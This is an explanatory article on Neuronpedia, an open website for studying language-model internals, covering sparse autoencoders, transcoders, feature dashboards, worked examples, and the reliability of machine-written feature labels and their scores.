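# Neuronpedia: a shared website for studying the inside of language models

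## What is Neuronpedia, and what do its entries describe?

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023. It combines a public database of what researchers have found inside language models with tools for running experiments on those models, either in a web browser or through an API (an interface for other software). Users don't need their own graphics processor. The models, which include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, are open, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes its role as speeding up researchers' work by doing everything except the research. For example, when a research group publishes a new method, Neuronpedia's staff build and host a display for it.

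In November 2026 Neuronpedia's home page listed 43 models and advertised more than five terabytes of data and a search over 50 million "latents" and vectors. Latents, also called features, are the site's main kind of entry. Each is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that a small helper network has learned to pick out. The whole collection is larger than 50 million. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, already counted more than 60 million features and similar entries for 11 models in March 2025. In January 2026 Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced over 64 million more for ten versions of Gemma 3, though they were still uploading some of the pages. Unless the site has since deleted a large share of the older entries, the total is probably above 120 million.

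Two other kinds of entry describe attention heads and neurons, which are parts that the model's developers built into it. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Neuronpedia had pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Neuronpedia added pages for 8.6 million neurons on 9 November 2026. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, listed nine models with neuron pages, and the documentation now lists ten.

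### What a model computes on each token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass these numbers through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention block, whose heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's numbers separately.

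Both blocks add their results to one list of numbers per token, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum. For layer i:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the residual stream after the layer, aᵢ is the output of the attention block, and mᵢ is the output of the MLP. Before the first layer, r₀ is the list of numbers that represents the token. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token that could come next.

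Neurons sit inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the length of the residual stream. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. A neuron has an input side (the patterns in the stream that make it active) and an output side (a fixed list of numbers that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation). For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" to the model's answer both when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*).

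### Superposition

Many neurons seemed to stand for more than one thing, which made it harder to document a model by cataloguing its neurons. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the best-known case, a single neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early results on language models looked worse. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

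The leading explanation was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines a network in superposition as one that represents more sparse features than it has neurons, using nearly orthogonal directions. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A list of a thousand numbers allows a thousand such directions, and far more if the angles only need to be close to 90 degrees. Because the angles are not exact, reading off one concept also picks up a little of the others. This interference stays small as long as any one token involves only a few of the concepts, which is what "sparse" means. A single neuron is one axis of this space, and it becomes active for many concepts because their directions all point partly along that axis.

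The same essay warns against treating polysemanticity and superposition as synonyms. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause of it. A neuron would also look mixed if the model had no more concepts than neurons but stored them along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Nonlinear representations could have the same effect, as could computations that combine parts without any separate features.

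In 2026 several groups reopened the question. Cammarata, who helped to find the original examples in image models, now thinks that he and his colleagues misread them. In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He notes that these percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations. He thinks that a neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture has often expanded from one pattern to others during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view by experiment in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every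 pass and found that the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Arora and colleagues suggest that one reason neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons is that those comparisons used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. When they measured the neurons before that matrix, they needed about a hundredth as many components to explain a behaviour. On a test of subject-verb agreement, roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb.

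This is good evidence that strong neuron activations are more readable than most of the field assumed, but weaker evidence against superposition itself. Tigges and colleagues still find some neurons that are truly polysemantic. Their most striking figure is 95% accuracy in predicting from a written description whether a neuron will fire, but it comes from an easy comparison with random text. Cammarata, at the company Goodfire, is also one of their co-authors, so the two Goodfire studies are not independent. In any case, most of Neuronpedia's entries come from the years when researchers assumed superposition and built tools to undo it.

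### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The main such tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations from one place in a finished model, leaving the model itself unchanged. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its two halves. An encoder turns the activations into a longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Write x for the activations, f for the longer list and x̂ for the reconstruction. In the simplest version:

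f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix E has one row of weights for each feature, and D has one column for each feature, which is the feature's direction. The matching number in f is the feature's activation, which measures how strongly that direction is present. The lists b and c are constant offsets. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small over a large body of text. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of D at one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making f smaller and D larger.

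As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the model's activations are only three numbers long, and x = (3, 4, 2) on some token. The SAE has four features, with offsets of zero and meanings invented for this example.

| Feature | Direction (column of D) | Encoder weights (row of E) | Activation on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 3 − 4 = −1, so 0 |
| Cats | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | −6 + 4 = −2, so 0 |
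| Law | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Chemistry | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 |

The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), a perfect reconstruction. The token is strongly related to chemistry and somewhat related to law, so it may come from a patent. The first of the three numbers rises for both dates and chemistry, so someone who looked only at that number would call it polysemantic.

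With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7. The decoder could also have rebuilt x exactly from dates at 3, cats at 4 and law at 2, but the loss would then be 0.9, so training pushes towards the answer with chemistry. Dropping law as well would cut the penalty to 0.5 but add a reconstruction error of 4, raising the loss to 4.5. The loss doesn't measure whether the model uses the chemistry direction or whether a person could name it. The hope behind SAEs is that short descriptions tend to use directions that meet both conditions.

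Real SAEs are much larger. One that Neuronpedia hosts for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features, of which an average of 77 are active at a time, according to its configuration. That is less than half of one percent. It uses a variant of ReLU called JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Other designs keep a fixed number of the largest activations and discard the rest. None of them reconstructs a real model's activations perfectly, and Arora and colleagues list other faults. In splitting, one concept is divided among several narrower features. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some cases where it applies, because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature is therefore a direction that helped one SAE compress one set of activations. Another SAE, trained on the same activations with a different size or penalty, may divide them differently.

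A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE but a different target. Its input is what goes into an MLP, and researchers train it to predict what comes out:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

If an MLP turned the toy list (3, 4, 2) into (0, 1, 5), an SAE on the input would have to return (3, 4, 2), while a transcoder would have to return (0, 1, 5). An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, and a transcoder describes a step of computation. Researchers can replace an MLP with a transcoder that imitates it and trace how one feature influences the next, which is why the site's diagrams of a model's reasoning rely on transcoders.

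### How to read an entry's address

Every feature on the site has an address in three parts: the model, the source and the index. The source is one set of features from one place in one model. The guide to Neuronpedia's Python library gives the example gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232.

The model is gemma-2-2b, the version of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. In the source, 3 is the layer, which is the fourth because the site counts layers from zero. The term gemmascope refers to Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2. The letters att stand for attention, because these SAEs read the outputs of a layer's attention heads before the layer combines them and adds them to the residual stream. The 16k is the width, 16,384 features, and the index, 4232, identifies one of those features.

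The index identifies a feature only within its own source. Neuronpedia also hosts 3-gemmascope-res-16k, which has the same model, layer and width but covers the residual stream (res). Feature 4232 there comes from a different SAE and is unrelated to feature 4232 in the attention source. Sources from other teams follow the same pattern with other abbreviations. In 6-res-jb, jb stands for Joseph Bloom, who trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. *Sparse Autoencoder*, an older page of Neuronpedia's documentation, describes Bloom's 12 SAEs, one for each layer, as a set. Sets are grouped into releases, each of which usually corresponds to a research paper. Addresses in that older documentation have an @ sign after the model's name.

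Neurons and attention heads have simpler addresses because they are part of the model itself and need no SAE. Neuronpedia uses the layer number alone as the source for neurons, so gpt2-small/5 covers all the neurons in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The address of an attention head gives the model, the word "head", and then the head's layer and number, as in qwen3.5-0.8b/head/4/5.

An address guarantees only that a feature exists in some SAE. For example, the entry gemma-2-2b/0-gemmascope-att-16k/169 has no label, and Neuronpedia recorded no activation of its feature when running 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each (about 4.7 million tokens) through the model.

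### From a list of neurons to a shared platform

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin built it using data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and data from Neuroscope, an earlier collection by the researcher Neel Nanda. He also added a game in which visitors wrote explanations of neurons. In early 2024, with Bloom giving direction, the site dropped the game and began serving researchers who worked with SAEs. It added an API in March of that year. On 31 March 2025, Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of its data so that anyone could run a private copy or load their own models and features into it.

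In May 2025 Neuronpedia added circuit graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, through its first collaboration with the AI company Anthropic. During 2026 it added tools that do not depend on SAE features, such as natural language autoencoders in May and the Jacobian lens in July. In November it returned to neurons, one day before Tigges and colleagues published their case for them. The new collection has 8.6 million neurons, compared with about 37,000 in GPT-2 Small, the model the site started with.

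## What does a feature's page show, and how is it computed?

Neuronpedia calls a feature's page a dashboard. It shows passages of text in which the feature was most active, the share of tokens on which it was active at all, and the output tokens that its direction makes more or less likely. One or more labels at the top briefly describe the feature. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older guide to these pages, a language model wrote many of the labels after seeing the top activations. Such a label therefore summarises part of the page, and readers can check it against the rest.

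The page layout comes from Anthropic's research on SAEs. The *sae-vis announcement post* introduced an open-source library, written by the programmer Callum McDougall, that produces similar pages. *SAEDashboard*, the program that computes Neuronpedia's pages, is an extended version of that library.

### How Neuronpedia computes a dashboard

The calculation starts with a public dataset, cut into passages of equal length that the site calls prompts. For the source 0-res-jb in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. That makes 3,145,728 tokens. The steps are then:

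1. Run each prompt through the model and copy the activations at the place where the SAE reads them.
2. Pass them through the SAE's encoder to get the feature's activation on every token.
3. Sort the tokens by activation and keep the strongest examples, along with the text around them.
4. Count the tokens on which the activation is above zero and divide by the size of the sample. This is the activation density.
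5. Multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to get the tokens that it promotes and suppresses.

This source has 24,576 features and, by coincidence, the same number of prompts. A full record of its activations would contain about 77 billion numbers and take up 309 gigabytes at four bytes per number. SAEDashboard instead processes the features in batches, with 64 at a time in its example settings. Computing for the much larger Gemma Scope collection cost enough that Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, needed a separate grant for it, as Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* shows.

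The last step uses only the weights of the SAE and the model, so the choice of text doesn't affect it. The output matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Write d for the feature's direction and w for one token's row:

logit = w · d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The result is how much one unit of the feature's activation directly adds to that token's score. The chemistry feature from the toy SAE above has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the row for "acid" is (1, 2, 0), the logit is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Models exponentiate scores to turn them into probabilities, so each unit of activation multiplies the odds of "acid" by e^2.2, or about 9, relative to a token with a logit of zero. Two units multiply them by about 81. The page shows the ten tokens with the highest logits, the ten with the lowest, and a histogram of the logits for the whole vocabulary.

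### One page in full

The entry gpt2-small/0-res-jb/7013 is about neurons in the brain. Neuronpedia gives it two labels, "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" and "references to neurons and their characteristics". Its density is 0.033%, and its token lists follow.

| Promoted token | Logit | Suppressed token | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | 3.47 | Vend | −0.85 |
| neuron | 3.05 | aid | −0.77 |
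| neuronal | 2.27 | weather | −0.72 |
| hippocamp | 1.71 | edd | −0.72 |
| cortical | 1.69 | Carnival | −0.71 |
| cortex | 1.67 | styles | −0.70 |
| synaptic | 1.64 | irl | −0.70 |
| neural | 1.58 | tar | −0.69 |
| hippocampus | 1.52 | Destruction | −0.65 |
| dopamine | 1.50 | bris | −0.65 |

The promoted tokens have an obvious theme, but the suppressed tokens don't, and their logits are much smaller. This is normal. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a study of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, notes that negative logits are often uninterpretable.

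Neuronpedia lists the SAE's location as blocks.0.hook_resid_pre, which means the residual stream before the first layer. There the stream contains only the token and its position, because no attention head has yet added information from the surrounding text. The word "neuron" must therefore produce the same activation in an article about brains as in one about artificial networks, provided it is at the same position in the passage. The first label's "in brain-related contexts" may describe where the word usually appears, but the feature's activation can't depend on the surrounding text.

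GPT-2 Small also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into numbers and to turn its final numbers into scores. So for a feature located before the first layer, the logits mostly measure how similar each token's representation is to the feature's direction. The promoted list for 7013 is probably better read as words the feature responds to than as words the model will write next.

The density of 0.033% means that the feature activates on about 1,040 tokens in the sample, or one in 3,000. That seems high for words as specialised as "neuron" and "cortex" in ordinary web pages, so many of the activations are probably weaker responses to other words that neither label covers.

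Another feature in the same source, number 550, has "prompt", "Prompt" and "prompts" as its top tokens. Tokens further down the list include "timely", "speedy" and "swift", which fit the adjective, and "alert" and "popup", which fit the noun. One of the feature's two labels describes commands that require a response from the user. The other gives the word "prompt" and its variations, which is as much as a feature at this position could detect.

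### What the token lists leave out

Ten tokens are a small part of a vocabulary of about 50,000. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* describes feature 4467 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, whose purpose wasn't obvious from its dashboard. When the researchers split the full histogram by whether a token begins with a space, they found that the feature promotes tokens that don't. Feature 89 in the same layer seemed to promote pairs of capital letters, but the histogram suggested that it promotes words in capitals more generally.

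The lists also cover only the direct path from the feature to the output, but a feature in an early or middle layer can act mostly by changing what later layers do. For example, Neuronpedia labels a feature in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B "references to API endpoints and related programming elements", but its top logits are only 0.07, for fragments such as "entions" and "illisecond". The feature may still be important, but this list gives little evidence either way. *Query Lens*, a method that also counts effects through later parts of the model, produced coherent token lists for some features that had seemed uninterpretable.

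For other features, the lists are the most useful part of the page. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The researchers found no simple description of the text that activates it. On Neuronpedia's page for a feature about documentation links, both lists are readable. The feature promotes headings such as "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and suppresses "official" and "documentation" in several languages. That page gives the negative logits without minus signs, so readers have to rely on the column headings.

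### Similar features and the test box

The list of similar features ranks other features by cosine similarity, usually within the same source. This measures the angle between two directions:

cosine similarity = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ × ‖d′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the toy SAE, cats (0, 1, 0) and chemistry (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a similarity of 0.8. Yet on the token in that example, chemistry had an activation of 5 and cats had none, because the encoder weights, not these directions, determine when a feature is active. Two features with a high similarity add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction, but they may do so on different tokens.

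Shared top tokens don't prove that two features match, either. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares two features from separately trained SAEs that both have "mom", "dad" and "my" as top tokens. On documents about families, its method matched almost all of the first feature's activity to the second, but this covered only about 55% of the second feature's activity.

Users can enter their own text in the test box. The site then runs the model and the SAE on that text and shows the feature's activation on each token. Neuronpedia does not store these tests because they need little computing power.

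Such tests can answer questions that the examples don't. Feature 18206 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small promotes girls' names and is active on the token "Carol". GPT-2 splits "Carole" into "Car" and "ole", and the feature is strongly active on "ole". It is not active on "ole" alone, so at this layer its activation depends on the earlier token. A good test also includes text that should leave the feature inactive. *SAEExplainer* (2026) automates this by having a language model write two sets of texts from a label, one meant to produce high activations and the other low ones. The score is the difference between the average peak activations of the two sets.

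### How much text is enough?

The size of the text sample varies a lot between sources. The Llama 3.1 8B page above and the GPT-2 page both use 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens. Neuronpedia used 32,768 prompts of the same length for a small model called Pythia-70M. It used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens for a source from Gemma Scope 2, the newer collection for Gemma 3. The table shows how often two hypothetical features would be active in each sample.

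| Sample | Tokens | Activations at a density of 0.006% | Activations at one per ten million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small and Llama Scope | 3.1 million | about 190 | 0.3 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.2 million | about 250 | 0.4 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 122 million | about 7,300 | 12 |

If activations were independent, the smallest sample would contain no activation of the rarer feature about 73% of the time. Activations actually cluster in documents on one subject, so the chance of missing the feature is higher. An empty page is therefore weak evidence that a feature is dead, meaning it never activates.

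A larger sample gives a better estimate of density and a better chance of finding rare features, but it also makes the top examples more extreme and less typical of the feature. If a page displays 20 top examples, they would be about the strongest 10% of 190 activations, but only about the strongest 0.3% of 7,300.

The kind of text and the length of its passages also affect how many features activate. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active. The share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1% with text closer to the training data, even in the shorter passages. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports that about 1% of 131,072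 features in an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed inactive over 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text.

Densities from different sources are hard to compare because they are computed on different text. The Gemma Scope 2 page uses chat conversations, while the Llama page uses SlimPajama, a general collection of text. What counts as rare also depends on the number of features in the SAE. In choosing features for a test set, *ContextBench* (2025) treats a density below 0.1% as low for Gemma Scope, but uses a limit of 0.012% for the Llama Scope SAEs, which have more features.

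### When the top examples mislead

Researchers knew about the problem before SAEs became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early Google language model, and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they checked. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, but historical events or sentences starting with a date in text from Wikipedia. The pattern changed again on novels. The neurons they checked averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

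In their control experiment, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences chosen at random. A coherent set of examples on a dashboard is thus poor evidence that a direction means anything special to the model. The study looked at BERT's neurons, not SAE features, and used one list of numbers per sentence instead of one per token, so the percentages may not carry over to Neuronpedia.

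Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with SAEs in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They repeatedly drew new examples for about 250 features in each of two models. A language model wrote a label from the examples, and another scored how well the label matched the feature's activity. In Pythia-160M, lasting differences between features explained at most 35% of the variation in scores between draws, and essentially none under two of the four scoring methods. Features that looked clear with one set of examples often didn't with another, although the average score barely changed.

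#### Weak activations

Top examples leave out the weaker activations, which are often less consistent. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a feature that predicts "board" when a text repeats an earlier passage containing that word. In a simple test, strong activations matched this description closely, but many weak ones did not. Some of these were real cases that the test had missed, and interference from superposition may explain others. The SAE's dictionary of about 16,000 features may also have been too small, because a concept without its own feature can appear as weak activations of several unrelated features.

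How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. Most of the total activation of the "board" feature still came from genuine cases, and weak activations have a much smaller direct effect on the output, as the exponential arithmetic above shows. But someone who used a feature as a detector and counted every activation above zero would get many false alarms.

Some features are broad even when strongly active. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes one on Neuronpedia, feature 5132 in an OpenAI SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. The feature responds with similar strength to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell", so a short list of examples could easily make it look narrower than it is. Neuronpedia's new neuron pages may have the same problem, since *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that different concepts often correspond to different ranges of one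 neuron's activation.

#### Cases where the feature stays silent

Top examples show text that activates a feature, but not text that should activate it and doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such failures in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. They gave a language model 15 examples of text that activated a feature and asked for ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 by a fifth or fewer.

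These failures don't seem to come from poor writing by the language model. Human judges, who didn't know where the texts came from, rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. One known cause is that more specific features absorb general ones, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied in *A is for Absorption*.

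The 82 features are 6% of the well-scored group, so most pages with a clear pattern probably pass this test. However, the true share of unreliable features could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had already dropped 79% of their original 10,000 features. They excluded those with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and those that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text.

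Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another cause of low sensitivity in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active on each token. A small change of wording can turn a feature off just because another feature's activation becomes larger. In GPT-2, raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, but cut the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497.

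#### Important features and missing ones

Browsing pages at random gives every feature equal weight, but a few features contribute much more than others to an SAE's total activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret than the rest, so a sample of easily interpreted pages could give too favourable a picture of the SAE.

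Concepts that the SAE never learned have no page, so a search that finds no feature for a concept does not show that the model lacks that concept. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* divides the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct into absent features and two kinds of error.

### Pages for negative activations

Most SAE features have activations of zero or above, so their pages need only one set of top examples. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a different dashboard for a small OpenAI model that writes Python code. OpenAI trained the model with most of its weights set to zero. Its neurons' positive and negative activations both carry meaning, so the page shows the top examples of each side by side, with separate labels. For example, one neuron is most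 positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on "sorted", the name of a built-in function.

Neuronpedia's staff also had to change the text sample. Ordinary Python files contain comments, variable names and strings with words the model had never seen in training, which made the top examples uninterpretable. The staff removed or replaced these words and recomputed the dashboards, which gave clearer results. They still warn researchers to be careful with this release, because nobody has fully validated it.

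## Who writes the labels, and how far can they be trusted?

Language models write nearly all of Neuronpedia's labels. By March 2025 the site had more than 50 million of them, compared with about 10,000 that people had written in a game on the site in 2023.

### The labelling game

Each puzzle in the game was one neuron of GPT-2 Small, starting with layer 6. The player saw the passages that most activated the neuron, then either voted for an existing label or wrote a new one. In a later mode, players checked whether labels were accurate and earned "Bones", a currency they could spend on hats for their character and its pet.

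A language model scored each new label with a method from OpenAI. The model used the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a test passage, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations. Each score cost about $0.24. Lin paid for them out of his own savings, so he limited players to three new labels a day at first, and later ten.

The scores often didn't account for context. If a neuron was most active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the label "the word 'cat'" could score higher than the more accurate "cat with a color before it".

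Lin reports that half of the players' labels scored higher than GPT-4's. The comparison was not controlled, because players could read existing labels before writing their own and skip neurons they found hard. It also relied on the same flawed score. Still, it suggests that GPT-4's labels could have been much better.

Lin had hoped to use the scored labels to train models that would explain neurons accurately. He dropped the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question, and he wanted the site to be useful to more researchers. Players could not have labeled SAE features fast enough anyway, since Bloom's 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small alone have about 295,000 features.

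### How language models write labels

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first automated labelling method in 2023. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, with each token on its own line followed by its activation, and asked it to describe the pattern. They labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL this way. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the labels, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Neuronpedia adopted the method under the name oai_token-act-pair and used it as its main one until 2025.

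The prompt contains nothing about what the feature does to the model's output. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, announced a replacement called np_max-act-logits that adds two lists: the tokens that the feature promotes, and the tokens that came immediately after its strongest activations. It also asks for a short answer without padding such as "tokens related to". Lin compared the two methods on features of Gemma 2 2B transcoders:

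| Feature | Older method | np_max-act-logits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, 5943 | A mix of locations, political words and code | cities |
| Layer 20, 14110 | citation numbers | say 8 |
| Layer 21, 11060 | A 23-word description | sounds |

The label "cities" came from the promoted tokens, which were all cities. The label "say 8" came from the other list, because the token after each of the strongest activations was "8". Neuronpedia writes "say" in a label when a feature seems to predict the next token.

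However, the tokens that feature 14110 promotes are unrelated to the number 8, so the label describes what came next in the sample text. The feature might still cause the model to write "8" through later layers, but only an experiment on the model would show whether it does.

Neuronpedia ran the new method on layers 16 to 25 of these transcoders and uses the results in its circuit graphs. Lin warned that the method might miss subtle patterns across longer passages, although he had not yet found an example.

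Earlier tests gave less reason to expect an improvement. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that giving Llama 3 70B more information, such as promoted tokens, did not significantly raise the scores of its labels and sometimes made them vaguer. But the scores measured only how well a label predicts the text that activates a feature, so a label like "cities" would not score higher for describing the output. The group also found that labels based only on the strongest examples did worse than those based on examples from the whole range of activations. This is a concern for np_max-act-logits, which uses the strongest examples.

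In November 2025 Neuronpedia introduced a "General Explainer", designed for models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* lists the Gemma Scope labels that the site refreshed with it, all for SAEs on the residual stream:

| Model | SAE widths | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16k and 65k | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
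| Gemma 2 9B | 16k and 131k | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 16k and 131k | 9, 20, 31 |

The site also added pages for three layers of Gemma 2 27B (10, 22 and 34). The refresh left out the SAEs for attention and MLP outputs, and for most layers of the residual stream. Someone who compares layer 16 with layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B may therefore be comparing two labelling methods as well as two layers.

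### Labels without example texts

In May 2026 Neuronpedia's staff tried describing features with a natural language autoencoder, a method that needs no example texts. The autoencoder is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes how the staff gave the first model a feature's direction in place of an activation. Some of the descriptions matched the feature's top examples and its existing label.

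Lin and Chanin say the describing model is cheaper to run than a frontier model, and that nobody has to choose a prompt or a set of examples. But they advise taking the results with "a massive block of salt", since they don't know why the method sometimes works. Natural language autoencoders can also make up descriptions that are fluent but wrong.

Francesco Zaffino, a contributor to the site, then tried using one model's autoencoder to label another model's features. In *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, he mapped 45 feature directions from Qwen 2.5 7B into the activation space of Gemma 3 27B. The descriptions from Gemma's autoencoder matched those from Qwen's own autoencoder much more closely than descriptions of random directions did. This is evidence that the mapping preserves some meaning, but both autoencoders could still be wrong about what activates a feature.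 Lin and Chanin also report that Zaffino's descriptions contained fewer of the model's random quirks when he first made the feature's direction more like an ordinary activation.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to label features from their directions alone, using up to 48,000 of Neuronpedia's better labels for one SAE. On features it had not seen, the best model agreed with the site's label 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the test set. This is good evidence that directions carry much of the information in labels. However, the agreement test was lenient, because it accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the original, or strongly associated with it.

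### Scoring a label

The score from the game, called the simulation score, is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all the test tokens, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Researchers now more often use two simpler tests, which Paulo and colleagues applied at scale. In detection, a language model reads a label and decides whether each of several passages activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens fit the label.

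EleutherAI's post discusses a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test has ten passages that activate this feature, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten passages that don't activate it. The usual score is:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages judged active + share of inactive passages judged inactive)

A judge that guesses scores 0.5 on average. The table shows the scores three labels would get if the judge applied each one perfectly. In one version of the test, the inactive passages are random text without the word "stop". In the other, they all contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop".

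| Label | Active passages found | Score with random text | Score with other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

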